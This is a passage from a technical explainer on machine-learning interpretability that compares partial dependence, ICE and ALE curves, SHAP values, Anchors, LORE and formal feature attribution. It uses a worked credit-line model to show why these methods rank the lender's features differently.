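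In a final example, an automatic program combined several dozen models to predict the noise made by an aircraft wing section in NASA wind-tunnel experiments. Measured by partial dependence variance, the sound's frequency scored 5.5 and a measure of the airflow's thickness along the wing scored 3.3. The other three features scored between 0.5 and 1.4. These scores are in decibels, like the predictions, which makes them easy to interpret. The experiment doesn't show whether another method would have ranked the five features the same way.

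### What happens to individuals

The average prediction rises by 6.4 when everyone's payment history changes from bad to good. This averages a rise of 8 for the 80% of applicants who have a job and no change for the rest.

We can draw a separate curve for each applicant, showing how the prediction changes as one feature varies and the applicant's other features stay the same. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. *Peeking Inside the Black Box* (2013) introduced the separate curves, called individual conditional expectation (ICE) curves, because the average can hide what happens to individuals.

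Averaging can hide a feature's effect completely. For example, a lender might give a credit line of 10 to everyone outside the city. In the city, it gives 13 to applicants with a good payment history and 7 to those with a bad one. Half of the applicants have a good history, wherever they live, so the average line is 10 both inside and outside the city. The partial dependence curve for living in the city is therefore flat, and the importance computed from it is zero, even though moving to or from the city would change every applicant's line by 3.

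For the treasurer, zero is the correct answer, because he needs the same amount of money wherever the applicants live. It would be a strange thing to tell an applicant who has just lost 3 by moving. (A model can even have two features that both have flat curves and determine its output between them.)

Greenwell and Boehmke suggest measuring the spread of each ICE curve and then averaging the results, and they think it is "probably safest to always use ICE curves". This method gives living in the city an importance of 1.5 instead of 0 if half the applicants live there. It gives the same figures for the credit-line model, because no feature in that model raises some people's lines and lowers other people's. The two versions also gave similar results on Friedman's benchmark. However, the ICE version doesn't measure how far the average moves, so the original is still the better choice for someone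 with the treasurer's problem.

Herbinger and colleagues illustrate this masking with a model of bicycle rentals. The hour of the day affects rentals differently on working days and days off, and the average curve represents neither well. ICE curves can show that the average is misleading, but they don't identify which other feature is responsible. Herbinger and colleagues therefore developed a method that searches for ways to split the data, such as into working days and days off, so that the individual curves within each part are as alike as possible. Each part then gets its own partial dependence curve. Because a feature can now have several curves, ranking the features requires a further rule for combining them.

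### Applicants who could not exist

Partial dependence gives every case the same value of one feature and leaves the other features unchanged. If the features are related, this can produce impossible cases. *Partial Dependence Plot (PDP)* gives the example of a model that predicts walking speed from height and weight. To find the average prediction for a height of two metres, we set everyone's height to two metres, including that of people who weigh less than 50 kilograms.

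Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, calls this a serious pitfall. The curve's average includes the model's predictions for such people, however arbitrary those predictions are. Interventional SHAP has the same weakness because the value it gives each coalition is a partial dependence. Herbinger and colleagues add that the danger is greatest with flexible models such as neural networks.

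In *Explainability in machine learning*, a 2026 post on a blog for Bank of England staff, Cickovic and Serafino tested how much correlation between features affects rankings. They generated two versions of a dataset with 50,000 rows and 50 features, one with independent features and one with correlated features. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise. They fitted four types of model, ranked the features with partial dependence, SHAP and two other methods, and compared each ranking with the true order of the weights. They repeated the experiment 500 times.

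With independent features, all the methods came close to the true order. With correlated features, the typical rank correlation with the true order fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, and in some runs it was negative. Features among the true top three sometimes dropped out of the top ten. The median correlation between features was only about 0.20, though a few pairs were more closely related.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that the methods become unreliable under realistic conditions. Their experiment supports a somewhat weaker claim, because they compared the rankings with the formula that generated the data, not with what the fitted models had learned. One of the four models was linear regression, whose partial dependence curve is always a straight line with the fitted coefficient as its slope. Impossible cases can't distort that line, so any error in that model's ranking must come from the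 fitted coefficients or from how the ranking turns slopes into importance.

One remedy is to average only over cases that actually have the value in question, but this has the same drawback as conditional SHAP. Suppose the two credit bureaus from the SHAP example give scores from 0 to 100 that nearly always match, and the lender still uses only bureau A's. The curve for B would rise almost as steeply as the curve for A. Apley compares this error to leaving a relevant variable out of a regression.

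His own solution, accumulated local effects (ALE), also starts with real cases, such as the applicants who score about 80 from B. But it averages changes in their credit lines rather than the credit lines themselves. For each applicant, it calculates how much the line would change if B's score went from, say, 79 to 81, which here is zero. It does this for each small interval of scores, then adds up the average changes from the lowest score to the highest. The curve for B is flat, and the model never has to make a prediction for an applicant who scores 80 from one bureau and 20 from the other.

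Zhu and Apley measure a feature's importance using ALE. Their simplest version takes the variance of the ALE curve, as partial dependence variance does with the partial dependence curve. Their preferred version follows many separate paths through the data without averaging them first, so it also picks up interactions. In their tests, it ranked features much as SHAP did when the model predicted well on unusual inputs, and it was closer to the truth than SHAP when the model predicted badly on them. Zhu and Apley were testing their own measure, though, and Greenwell and Boehmke, who mention ALE as a possible replacement for partial dependence in vip, say they haven't really tried it.

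ALE also depends on small changes, but a yes-or-no feature can only switch from one value to the other. If the bureaus reported only "good" or "bad" and always agreed, changing B's report alone would create an applicant who could not exist.

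## Which features appear in the rules that fix a prediction?

The complaints desk manager and the treasurer both deal in amounts of money. An applicant the lender has just refused may care only about the decision and want to know which facts settled it. We can use a local rule to identify those facts.

### Adding conditions until the decision is settled

*Anchors* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2018) presented a widely used method for finding such rules. It needs only the model's predictions, so it works on any model that sorts cases into classes. A rule is an anchor if its precision, the share of cases meeting it that get the same class, reaches a chosen threshold (95% in the paper). If several rules pass, the method chooses the one with the highest coverage, the share of all cases that meet it.

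The search starts with an empty rule, which applies to everybody. It tries adding each fact about the case as a condition, keeps the one that gives the highest precision, and repeats this until the rule passes the threshold. Take a refused applicant with no job, a bad payment history and no collateral. The lender refuses 19.6% of all applicants, so the empty rule has a precision of 19.6%. Adding "bad history" leaves it at 19.6%, adding "no collateral" raises it to 20%, and adding "no job" raises it to 98%, so the search stops there. The remaining 2% of unemployed applicants have collateral, and the lender approves them.

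Nobody can calculate these percentages exactly for a large model, so Anchors estimates them by running the model on random cases. Choosing which condition to add is like looking for the slot machine with the best odds in as few pulls as possible, and Ribeiro and colleagues use an algorithm designed for that problem. At each step, the algorithm tests the condition that looks best so far and the rival that could most plausibly still beat it. It stops when the results show with high confidence that no rival is better by more than a set margin. If the estimate is still too uncertain to tell whether the winning rule passes the threshold, the algorithm draws more cases. The resulting rule is very likely, but not certain, to pass.

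Each added condition also lowers the coverage, which *MAnchors* (2025) describes as the rule going from general to specific. The simplest version of the search ignores coverage and favours short rules, which usually apply to more cases. The full version keeps several candidate rules at each step and returns the one with the highest coverage among those that pass. Some programs use the simple approach. *A Sea of Words* (2022), a study of Anchors on text, reports that the default program for text minimises the number of conditions. *Nothing Else Matters* (2016), a forerunner of the method, also minimised this number, treating a rule's length as a measure of the effort needed to read it.

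If we prefer high coverage, the credit-line model gives these rules at 95% precision:

| Applicants | Share | Rule | Decision | Precision | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employed | 80% | Employed | Approve | 100% | 80% |
| Unemployed, no collateral | 19.6% | Not employed | Refuse | 98% | 20% |
| Unemployed, with collateral | 0.4% | Has collateral | Approve | 100% | 2% |

Employment appears in the rules for 99.6% of applicants and collateral in the rules for 0.4%. Payment history appears in none because it never changes the decision. Employment therefore ranks first by frequency in the rules, second by mean absolute SHAP value and last by partial dependence variance.

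### What the rules depend on

The 1.6% of applicants who have both a job and collateral could have received a different rule. "Has collateral" also guarantees approval and is as short as "employed". Its only disadvantage is that it covers fewer applicants, so a program that minimises length could return either rule. Günther and colleagues point out that a case can have several valid anchors, whereas its SHAP values are unique once we have defined them.

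The threshold matters more in this model. At 99%, "not employed" no longer meets the threshold on its own, and the rule for refused applicants becomes "not employed and no collateral". Collateral then appears in 20% of rules instead of 0.4%.

How often a feature appears in the rules also depends on the population. Suppose 96% of applicants had a job instead of 80%, and the lender's formula stayed the same. The lender would then approve 96.1% of all applicants, so the empty rule would pass the 95% threshold for every approved applicant. Only the 3.9% who are refused would get a rule with any conditions, so employment would appear in 3.9% of rules instead of 99.6%.

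In a realistic model, rule length also varies from case to case. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a model of 400 decision trees to predict which loans on the Lending Club website would go bad. For one loan, a credit score of at most 649 was enough to predict a bad loan. For another, the rule required both a score between 649 and 699 and a loan amount between $5,400 and $10,000. Cases near the model's decision boundary may need longer rules, so counting how many rules mention each feature gives those cases more influence.

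To test a rule on tabular data, Anchors keeps the values fixed by the rule and takes all the others from one randomly chosen real case. This raises the same issue as interventional SHAP. The lender in the earlier example uses only credit bureau A's report, although bureau B's report always agrees with it. To test the rule "good report from B", Anchors fixes B's report as good and draws A's from the whole population. Half of those reports are bad, so the rule has a precision of only 50%.

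*Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2021) uses the conditional version instead. B's report is then enough to predict approval, and A and B each give a valid explanation alone.

A rule describes the model only for the inputs it covers. If we know that the lender approves everyone with a job, we still don't know how it treats the unemployed. Günther and colleagues formalize this by calling an explanation informative if it narrows the possible models to a simpler family than the prediction alone would. They prove that anchors and SHAP values are not informative if the model could be any decision tree, but become informative if we already know that the tree has few levels.

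### Reading a rule off a small tree

In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) proposed LORE, another way to get a rule. LORE generates artificial cases similar to the one being explained, fits a small decision tree to the model's predictions for them, and reads the rule off the tree.

LORE generates the neighbours by changing copies of the case over ten generations. In each generation, it swaps some values between copies and replaces others with random values drawn according to their frequency in the data. It then keeps the copies most similar to the original but not identical to it. LORE runs this process twice, producing 500 neighbours that the model puts in the same class as the case and 500 in the other class.

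In one of the paper's examples, a bank refuses a loan to a clerk aged 22 with an income of 800. The clerk's path through the tree gives the rule "aged 25 or under, clerk, income at most 900". The tree also contains paths that end in approval, and LORE reports those that would require the fewest changes. In this case, either a higher income or a different job would lead to approval. Anchors doesn't report such changes.

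In the credit-line model, the closest approved neighbours of a refused applicant differ from that applicant only in having a job or only in having collateral. If LORE generates enough neighbours of both kinds, the tree has to test both features, and the rule is "not employed and no collateral". But LORE draws new values by frequency, and only 2% of applicants have collateral, so collateral may be rare among the neighbours. The tree might then leave out collateral and give the same rule as Anchors.

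A path can also include conditions that aren't needed to fix the prediction. If the tree splits on collateral first, an employed applicant without collateral gets the rule "no collateral and employed", although being employed is enough.

Guidotti and colleagues criticise Anchors for making the user choose a precision threshold. They describe their own method, LORE, as parameter-free, although it has settings for the number of neighbours and generations, which they fixed after some testing. LORE's rules don't have to meet a precision threshold, and its decision tree sometimes gave the case it was meant to explain a different class from the model. This happened about 6% of the time on a dataset of criminal defendants and 7.5% of the time on a dataset of borrowers.

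### Sets that guarantee the decision

If we can analyse the model's formula, we can require a rule to have no exceptions. *On Formal Feature Attribution and Its Approximation* (Yu, Ignatiev and Stuckey, 2023) uses sets of features for which every possible case with the same values gets the same class, and no smaller part of the set is enough to guarantee this. Such a set is a minimal sufficient set, which logicians call an abductive explanation.

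| Applicants | Share | Minimal sufficient sets |
|---|---|---|
| Employed, no collateral | 78.4% | {employment} |
| Employed, with collateral | 1.6% | {employment} and {collateral} |
| Unemployed, no collateral | 19.6% | {employment, collateral} |
| Unemployed, with collateral | 0.4% | {collateral} |

The set for a refused applicant must now include both features, because some applicants without a job are approved. An applicant with both a job and collateral has two sets, either of which is enough by itself to fix the prediction.

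With three yes-or-no features, we can check all eight combinations. Yu and colleagues describe a model with more features that predicts whether a person earns less than $50,000 a year. It adds up the outputs of three small trees and predicts a low income if the total is negative. For a man with a bachelor's degree who works at most 40 hours a week, the total is at most −0.001 whatever the values of the other features, so his education and working hours guarantee the prediction. His education and marital status together also guarantee it.

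Larger models may have a huge number of possible sets, so Yu and colleagues also look for minimal sets of features that could change the decision if their values changed. A refused applicant has two of these, employment alone and collateral alone, because gaining either would bring approval. Every sufficient set must contain at least one feature from each of them, or else the decision could change while everything in the sufficient set stayed the same. The only minimal sufficient set is therefore {employment, collateral}. The program collects both kinds of set as it runs, so we can stop it at any time and use what it has found.

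A guarantee has to hold even for combinations of feature values that never occur in practice. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the sets longer than a person would like. It also means that how rare a value is makes no difference. If only one applicant in a million had collateral, every refused applicant's set would still include collateral.

### From rules to a ranking

A rule has no built-in score for each feature, and researchers convert rules into scores in different ways.

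The simplest measure is to count the share of cases whose rule mentions the feature, as we did above. This uses only one rule per case, even if other rules would be equally valid.

Yu and colleagues instead find all the minimal sufficient sets for a case and score each feature by the share of those sets that contain it. They call this formal feature attribution. In the income example, education scores 100%, and working hours and marital status score 50% each. For an applicant with both a job and collateral, employment and collateral each score 50%. Averaged over all applicants, employment scores 98.8%, collateral 20.8% and payment history 0%.

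Collateral's score is 20.4 percentage points higher than the 0.4% we got from Anchors. Requiring a guarantee for refused applicants accounts for 19.6 of those points. The other 0.8 come from counting both sets for applicants who have both a job and collateral.

Amoukou and Brunel make the same kind of count, but accept sets that preserve the prediction with high probability. In their example from a simulated lung cancer dataset, where the required probability is 90%, one patient has five sufficient sets, and coughing is in four of them. If a program returned only the set with smoking and fatigue, we would not learn that coughing mattered.

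A feature in a set of two arguably matters more than one in a set of ten. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest a second version that divides each set's credit equally among its features. A refused applicant's employment and collateral then each get half the credit, which lowers the averages to 89% for employment and 11% for collateral.

Chatterjee, Colombo and Raimundo (2025), in *Multi-criteria Rank-based Aggregation for Explainable AI*, score the features in Anchors rules so that they can combine Anchors' results with those of other methods. Each feature's score is the share of the data that its condition excludes. If a rule requires an income between 40,000 and 45,000, and 90% of people have incomes outside that range, income scores 0.9. They reason that if a model is sensitive to a feature, its prediction is stable only within a narrow range of that feature's values, while an unimportant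 feature can take any value.

This makes sense for a feature such as income, but a yes-or-no feature has no range to narrow. Its score depends only on how common the applicant's value is. "Has collateral" scores 0.98 and "employed" scores 0.2, although either one guarantees approval. "Not employed" scores 0.8, so employment appears to matter four times as much to refused applicants as to employed ones. We can average these scores over all applicants to get a global ranking.

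| How we convert the rules | Employment | Payment history | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of anchors that mention the feature | 99.6% | 0% | 0.4% |
| Share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it | 98.8% | 0% | 20.8% |
| The same, with each set's credit divided among its features | 89.0% | 0% | 11.0% |
| Average share of applicants its condition excludes | 31.7% | 0% | 0.4% |

The features rank in the same order in every row, but only because employment's lead is so large. Depending on the conversion, collateral either is negligible or matters to a fifth of applicants.

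Payment history scores zero throughout because all of these rules explain the decision. Amoukou and Brunel extended the idea to numerical predictions, where a set of features is sufficient if fixing them keeps the prediction close to its original value with high probability. If the credit line must stay within 0.5 of its original value with at least 95% probability, the set for an applicant with a line of 9 must include both employment and payment history. Across the population, employment is in 100% of these sets, payment history in 80% and collateral in 2%.

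### How much the rules vary

Amoukou and Brunel tested Anchors against their own method, Sufficient Rules, on data where they knew which features mattered. Each case had two coordinates, which placed it in one of two interlocking crescents, and 100 extra features. The crescent determined the class, but the class flipped whenever the first extra feature was positive. The other 99 had no effect. They trained a random forest (a model made of many decision trees), which learned the pattern almost perfectly, and then explained 1,000 of its predictions.

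| | Anchors | Sufficient Rules |
|---|---|---|
| Average rule length | 10 | 2 |
| Relevant features found | 80% | 100% |
| Share of selected features that were irrelevant | 48% | 3% |

Anchors produced clearly different rules for two cases that were very close together. Both rules included the first coordinate and the feature that flips the class, but each also included irrelevant features missing from the other. Amoukou and Brunel add that Anchors was "very sensitive to random seed", the starting point for the program's random numbers.

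The way Anchors builds its rules probably explains much of this. The class flips for about half of the cases, so no single feature helps predict it. Knowing only the coordinates, or only whether the class has flipped, leaves the odds at about 50%. When Anchors chooses its first condition, the relevant features therefore look no better than the irrelevant ones, and the choice depends on sampling noise. Seldon's example of a model that checks whether two features have the same sign would cause the same problem.

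To save time, Sufficient Rules searches only the ten features that the forest uses most often, which removes most of the irrelevant ones beforehand, whereas Anchors searched all the features. The test therefore doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the better definition of a rule and how much from this first selection.

The gap was smaller on real data. Amoukou and Brunel used three datasets, on criminal defendants (Compas), health survey participants (Nhanesi) and employees who might leave their company (Attrition). They measured how often a rule gave the right class on new cases, how many new cases it covered, and how many features it used.

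| Dataset | Method | Correct on new cases | Coverage | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compas | Anchors | 92% | 23% | 1.8 |
| Compas | Sufficient Rules | 95% | 30% | 1.6 |
| Nhanesi | Anchors | 96% | 31% | 1.8 |
| Nhanesi | Sufficient Rules | 97% | 41% | 1.3 |
| Attrition | Anchors | 95% | 74% | 0.8 |
| Attrition | Sufficient Rules | 95% | 76% | 1.2 |

Amoukou and Brunel say their method did better than anchors on every dataset, but on Attrition the two were equally accurate and the anchors were shorter on average. The anchors' average length was below one, so some had no conditions. We would expect this if the model predicts that nearly everyone will stay, as with the lender that approves 96% of applicants.

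The main weakness of Anchors in these tests was that it produced a few very long rules. On the health data, 704 of its 991 rules used a single feature, but 55 used six or more. Only four of the 997 Sufficient Rules were that long.

Anchors' rules also changed a great deal from one run to the next. Amoukou and Brunel made 50 copies of each of 100 cases, with changes too small to affect the prediction. Anchors produced an average of 10 different rules per case on Compas, about 7 on Nhanesi and 14 on Attrition, while Sufficient Rules produced between 1.1 and 1.5. When they ran Anchors repeatedly on exactly the same case, it still gave an average of 7 different rules on Compas.

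This is a serious problem for someone who is given a single rule to explain a decision. It may matter less for a global ranking, because irrelevant features that enter the rules by chance should be spread over many cases and partly average out. Amoukou and Brunel didn't test whether rankings based on anchors are stable.

### Rules that contradict each other

Two rules can pass the precision threshold and still contradict each other. In the credit-line model, "not employed" leads to refusal with 98% precision and "has collateral" leads to approval with 100% precision, but an unemployed applicant with collateral meets both conditions.

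Bobek and Mozolewski (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Epistemic Uncertainty in Local Rule-Based Explanations*, developed a way to find and reduce such conflicts. They treat two rules as contradictory if the rules predict different classes and the cases that meet both make up at least a minimum share of those that meet either. They count only cases in the neighbourhood of the one being explained, and set the minimum at 1% in their main experiments. If we take all applicants as the neighbourhood, 0.4% meet both of our rules and 21.6% meet at least one. The overlap is therefore 1.9%, so the rules count as contradictory.

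Their remedy is to add a condition to a rule that is too general, based on the cases where the two rules conflict. In our example, adding "no collateral" to the refusal rule removes the contradiction but also raises the share of rules that mention collateral from 0.4% to 20%, so making the rules consistent can change the features' importance.

Bobek and Mozolewski tried their method on six datasets, using rules from LUX, which fits small trees to the neighbourhood of a case, as LORE does. Their measure of contradiction gives more weight to rules that overlap heavily and use the same features. On average, this measure fell by 10.6%, from 0.0254 to 0.0230, so most of the contradiction remained. The accuracy of the rules hardly changed. However, they measured accuracy against the true classes in the data instead of the model's predictions, so we can't tell whether the new rules describe the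 model any better.

The reduction was much larger in an application to coal mining, where a model used sensor readings to recognise what a coal-cutting machine was doing. Experts had written rules for the same task. Bobek and Mozolewski left the experts' rules unchanged and narrowed the automatically generated ones wherever the two conflicted. Contradiction fell by 69%, and accuracy rose by 15%. This is a clear improvement for an engineer who wants reliable rules about the machine. But an explanation should also show where the model has learned something the experts would disagree with, and narrowing the generated rules to fit theirs could hide this.

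## Why can the three methods put different features first?

We now have three rankings of the lender's features, all calculated exactly from the same formula and the same population.

| Method | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | Payment history (3.2) | Employment (1.6) | Collateral (1.18) |
| Partial dependence variance | Collateral (4.2) | Payment history (3.2) | Employment (2.0) |
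| Rule importance | Employment (99.6%) | Collateral (0.4%) | Payment history (0%) |

Each feature comes first once, second once and last once, so a vote among the methods wouldn't settle the order either.

The three methods differ in several ways at once. SHAP and partial dependence describe the credit line, while the rules describe the decision. For SHAP we averaged absolute values, while partial dependence variance (PDV) is a standard deviation. Sampling noise can't be the reason the orders differ, because we didn't sample anything. To find out which differences between the methods change the order, we can remove them one at a time and recalculate.

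*GRANITE* (Herbinger, Laberge and colleagues, 2026) traces disagreement mainly to how methods handle interactions and how they handle features that depend on each other. It compares only explanations of the same kind, such as two explanations of single predictions or two measures of variance. Interactions and dependence explain very little of the disagreement in the table above, which has more ordinary causes. The lender's features are independent, and the interaction between employment and payment history does not affect the order in which SHAP and PDV rank them.

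### Averages and standard deviations

Collateral doesn't interact with other features, so SHAP and partial dependence give the same two values for its effect, +29.4 for applicants who have it and −0.6 for those who don't. But its importance is 1.18 by one method and 4.2 by the other, because we summarised those values differently.

Suppose a yes-or-no feature adds b to the prediction and a share p of all cases have it. Its SHAP value is (1 − p) × b for those cases and −p × b for the rest, which gives

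mean absolute SHAP = 2p(1 − p) × |b|

PDV = √(p(1 − p)) × |b|

A standard deviation squares each value's distance from the mean before averaging, so a few large values count for more. This affects rare features, which have a few very large SHAP values and many tiny ones.

| Share of cases with the feature | Mean absolute SHAP, if b = 1 | PDV, if b = 1 | PDV divided by SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.0 |
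| 20% | 0.32 | 0.40 | 1.3 |
| 5% | 0.095 | 0.218 | 2.3 |
| 2% | 0.039 | 0.140 | 3.6 |
| 0.1% | 0.002 | 0.032 | 15.8 |

Rare features therefore tend to rank higher under PDV. In the credit-line model, collateral ranks above payment history under PDV once about 1.2% of applicants offer it, but under mean absolute SHAP only once about 5.7% do. The two methods put different features first only between those two thresholds. In our example 2% of applicants offer collateral, so PDV puts collateral first and mean absolute SHAP puts payment history first.

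We can check that the summary is responsible by using the same one for both methods.

| Summary | Employment | Payment history | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average absolute SHAP value | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.18 |
| Average distance of the partial dependence curve from its mean | 1.6 | 3.2 | 1.18 |
| Standard deviation of the SHAP values | 2.2 | 3.3 | 4.2 |
| Standard deviation of the partial dependence curve (PDV) | 2.0 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

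The first two rows are identical, and the last two have the same order. SHAP and PDV disagree on this model only because SHAP averages absolute values while PDV takes a standard deviation.

Some researchers already summarise SHAP values in the second way. *CIMLA* (2023), which presents a method for inferring how causal networks differ, uses the root mean square of each feature's SHAP values. This equals their standard deviation because they average zero. The paper justifies the choice with a linear model whose features are independent and scaled to unit variance. The root mean square is then the size of the feature's coefficient, the usual measure of importance in such a model.

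The average absolute value doesn't have this property. With a coefficient of 1, it is 1.0 for a yes-or-no feature that half of cases have, 0.87 for a feature whose values are spread evenly over a range, 0.80 for one whose values follow a bell curve, and 0.28 for a yes-or-no feature that 2% of cases have. So for most continuous features the choice of summary matters only when two features are nearly tied, but for rare yes-or-no features it can matter a lot. The argument for the root mean square is weaker than it looks, because dividing a feature by its standard deviation already sets how much rarity counts, and a measure based on the standard deviation will then give a matching answer.

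### The credit line or the decision

When we summarize SHAP and PDV in the same way, the rules still differ from both as much as before. The rules explain the lender's decision to approve or refuse an application, so we can recalculate SHAP and PDV for that decision, counting approval as 1 and refusal as 0.

The average is now the approval rate, 0.804. The lender would approve only the 2% with collateral if nobody had a job, and 80% if nobody had collateral. It would approve everybody if everyone had a job or if everyone had collateral. Payment history doesn't affect the approval rate.

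| Measure, for the decision | Employment | Payment history | Collateral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.314 | 0 | 0.008 |
| PDV | 0.392 | 0 | 0.028 |
| Rule importance | 99.6% | 0% | 0.4% |

All three methods now rank employment first, collateral second and payment history last. Collateral no longer ranks first under PDV because a line of 30 and a line of 1 both count as approvals. Collateral changes the decision only for the 20% of applicants who have no job.

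Conversely, we can use rules to explain the credit line. Employment then appears in 100% of the rules, payment history in 80% and collateral in 2%, as calculated earlier. Payment history and collateral have swapped places, so the choice of output explains that part of the original difference. But employment still comes first, while it ranks second with SHAP and third with PDV. The rest of the difference must come from the rules themselves.

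Whether SHAP explains the log-odds or the decision can affect even the sign of a SHAP value. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* analyses a model with two independent, normally distributed features, for a case with average values for both. Neither feature moves the log-odds away from their average, so both SHAP values for the log-odds are zero. If the average log-odds are above the approval threshold, both SHAP values for the decision are positive, because learning that a feature is average rules out extreme values that could have led to refusal. For example, if the average log-odds are 1, the approval threshold is 0, and the two features change the log-odds with standard deviations of 2 and 1, their SHAP values for the decision are 0.24 and 0.09.

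SHAP values for the decision can also jump at the threshold. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of it have almost the same SHAP values for the log-odds but can have very different ones for the decision.

### What interactions add

In other models, interactions can change the order even if we use the same output and the same summary. To see how, we can split the model into separate effects, a technique called functional ANOVA (short for analysis of variance). It writes the model as a constant, plus a main effect for each feature, plus an interaction for each pair, and so on for larger groups. The credit-line model becomes

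credit line = 4.6 + 5(E − 0.8) + 6.4(H − 0.5) + 30(C − 0.02) + 8(E − 0.8)(H − 0.5)

The constant is the average line. The next three terms are the main effects and the last is the interaction between employment and payment history. Every term after the constant averages to zero over the population.

We get the terms from partial dependence. A feature's main effect is its partial dependence curve minus the overall average. To get the interaction of a pair, we set both features, average the predictions, and subtract the overall average and the two main effects. Larger groups work the same way. For the employed applicant with a good history, no collateral and a line of 9, the terms are 4.6 + 1.0 + 3.2 − 0.6 + 0.8, the same terms we used to derive the SHAP values from Shapley's axioms. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* (2026) credits the theorem behind this decomposition to Hoeffding in 1948 and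 Stone in 1994.

*Unifying local and global model explanations by functional decomposition* (Hiabu, Meyer and Wright, 2023) proves which of these terms each of the two methods includes. A partial dependence curve is the constant plus the feature's main effect, with no interactions. An interventional SHAP value is the main effect plus half of every two-way interaction involving the feature, a third of every three-way interaction, and so on. Our applicant's payment history has a main effect of +3.2, and adding half of the 0.8 interaction gives a SHAP value of +3.6.

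Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Feature-Based Explanations with Functional ANOVA and Cooperative Game Theory*, extend this into a classification of many more methods. They call a feature's main effect alone the pure effect, the main effect plus an equal share of each interaction the partial effect, and the main effect plus the whole of each interaction the full effect. These names can be confusing because partial dependence measures the pure effect, while SHAP measures the partial effect.

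If the features are independent, the terms are uncorrelated and their variances add up. Writing V(i) for the variance of feature i's main effect, V(S) for the variance of the interaction of a group S, and |S| for the number of features in the group, we get

PDV squared = V(i)

variance of the SHAP values = V(i) + Σ V(S) / |S|²

where the sum runs over every group of two or more features that includes i. The group's size is squared because half of an interaction has a quarter of its variance. For payment history, this gives 10.24 + 2.56 / 4 = 10.88, whose square root is 3.3, compared with a PDV of 3.2. The standard deviation of a feature's SHAP values can therefore never be below its PDV, and the two are equal only if the feature has no interactions. This doesn't hold for the mean absolute value, which for collateral was far below PDV.

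Sensitivity analysts have another way to include interactions. *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes* (2025) recounts Owen's 2014 argument that the variance of the main effects leaves out too much. Owen proposed using the Shapley value to divide the variance itself, so that each feature in a pair gets half of the variance from their interaction. On the credit-line model, the shares are 17.6 for collateral, 11.5 for payment history and 5.3 for employment. They add up to the full variance of 34.4, whereas the variances of the SHAP values add up to only 33.2.

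#### When interactions cancel out

The interaction in the credit-line model does not change payment history's mean absolute SHAP value. It raises the size of the SHAP value to 3.6 for the 80% of applicants who have a job and lowers it to 1.6 for the other 20%, so the average is 3.2, which is what the main effect alone would give. The same happens with any independent yes-or-no feature whose effect varies in strength between cases but never changes direction.

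Hiabu and colleagues point out that main effects and interactions can also cancel inside a single SHAP value. In their example, the prediction is x₁ + x₂ + 2x₁x₂, and both features have a mean of zero and a variance of one. If the features are independent, the SHAP value of x₁ is x₁ + x₁x₂. This is zero whenever x₂ is −1, although changing x₁ would still change the prediction.

Hiabu and colleagues suggest taking the absolute value of each term before adding up a feature's shares. Payment history would then score 3.84, employment 2.24 and collateral 1.18. The order stays the same, but the interaction now counts toward the scores. They admit that no theory yet supports this measure the way the axioms support SHAP.

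#### A product of two features

The effect of interactions is clearest in a model with no other effects. Suppose the prediction is A × B, and each feature is +1 or −1 with equal probability, independently of the other. If we set A to +1 for everyone, half of the predictions are +1 and half are −1, so the average is 0. The average is also 0 if we set A to −1. The same is true of B, so both partial dependence curves are flat and both PDVs are zero.

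Since there are no main effects, SHAP divides the product equally. Each feature gets +0.5 when the prediction is +1 and −0.5 when it is −1, so both have a mean absolute SHAP of 0.5. A rule that fixes the prediction needs both features, because knowing only one leaves +1 and −1 equally likely.

The two features are tied under every method, so the methods don't yet disagree about which comes first. But we can add a third feature, D, which raises or lowers the prediction by 0.2 with equal probability. We treat the sign of the prediction as the class.

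| Measure | A | B | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDV | 0 | 0 | 0.2 |
| Mean absolute SHAP | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Standard deviation of the SHAP values | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Share of minimal sufficient sets that contain it | 100% | 100% | 0% |

PDV now ranks first the feature that the other methods rank last, even though no value is rare. Using a standard deviation for SHAP doesn't remove the disagreement.

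#### Interactions in real data

Real models also have features like A and B, though usually less extreme. Hiabu and colleagues decomposed a model of bicycle rentals and found that the working-day feature has no main effect. On working days people rent more bicycles in the morning and fewer around noon and at night, and these differences roughly cancel over the day. A PDV ranking would put the feature near the bottom, although its SHAP values vary with the hour.

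Fumagalli and colleagues found a larger example in a model of California house prices. The median income of the area had almost no main effect, so its PDV would be close to zero, but it had a strong full effect, mostly because of interactions with latitude and longitude. However, latitude and longitude are correlated across California, and the variances of the terms add up only when features are independent, so the figures may mix interactions with correlation.

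In a single prediction, interactions can reverse the direction of a feature's effect. Fumagalli and colleagues gave a language model trained on film reviews the sentence "The acting was bad, but the movie enjoyable". The model scored it 0.81, compared with a baseline of 0.54. Although the word "but" has a negative effect by itself, its SHAP value is positive because it has strong positive interactions with "bad" and "enjoyable".

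These examples show that interactions can reorder features, but they don't show that this is common. *Generalized Functional ANOVA* compares estimated main effects with SHAP on several datasets and types of model, and reports strong overall agreement, including in the global rankings.

Plotting the individual (ICE) curves is one way to check for interactions. In the product model, half of the curves for A rise by 2 and half fall by 2. Langbein, Krzyziński and colleagues (2024) explain in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Survival Analysis* that curves of different shapes suggest an interaction, but that the shapes can be hard to compare if the curves start at different heights. They recommend shifting the curves to the same starting point. If the shifted curves overlap completely, the feature has no interactions.

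### Features that a rule can leave out

When we used rules to explain the credit line instead of the decision, employment still came first. One reason is that a rule either includes a feature or leaves it out, so the size of the effect doesn't matter once the feature is needed. If a good payment history added 800 instead of 8, its mean absolute SHAP would be a hundred times larger, but the feature would still appear in 80% of the rules.

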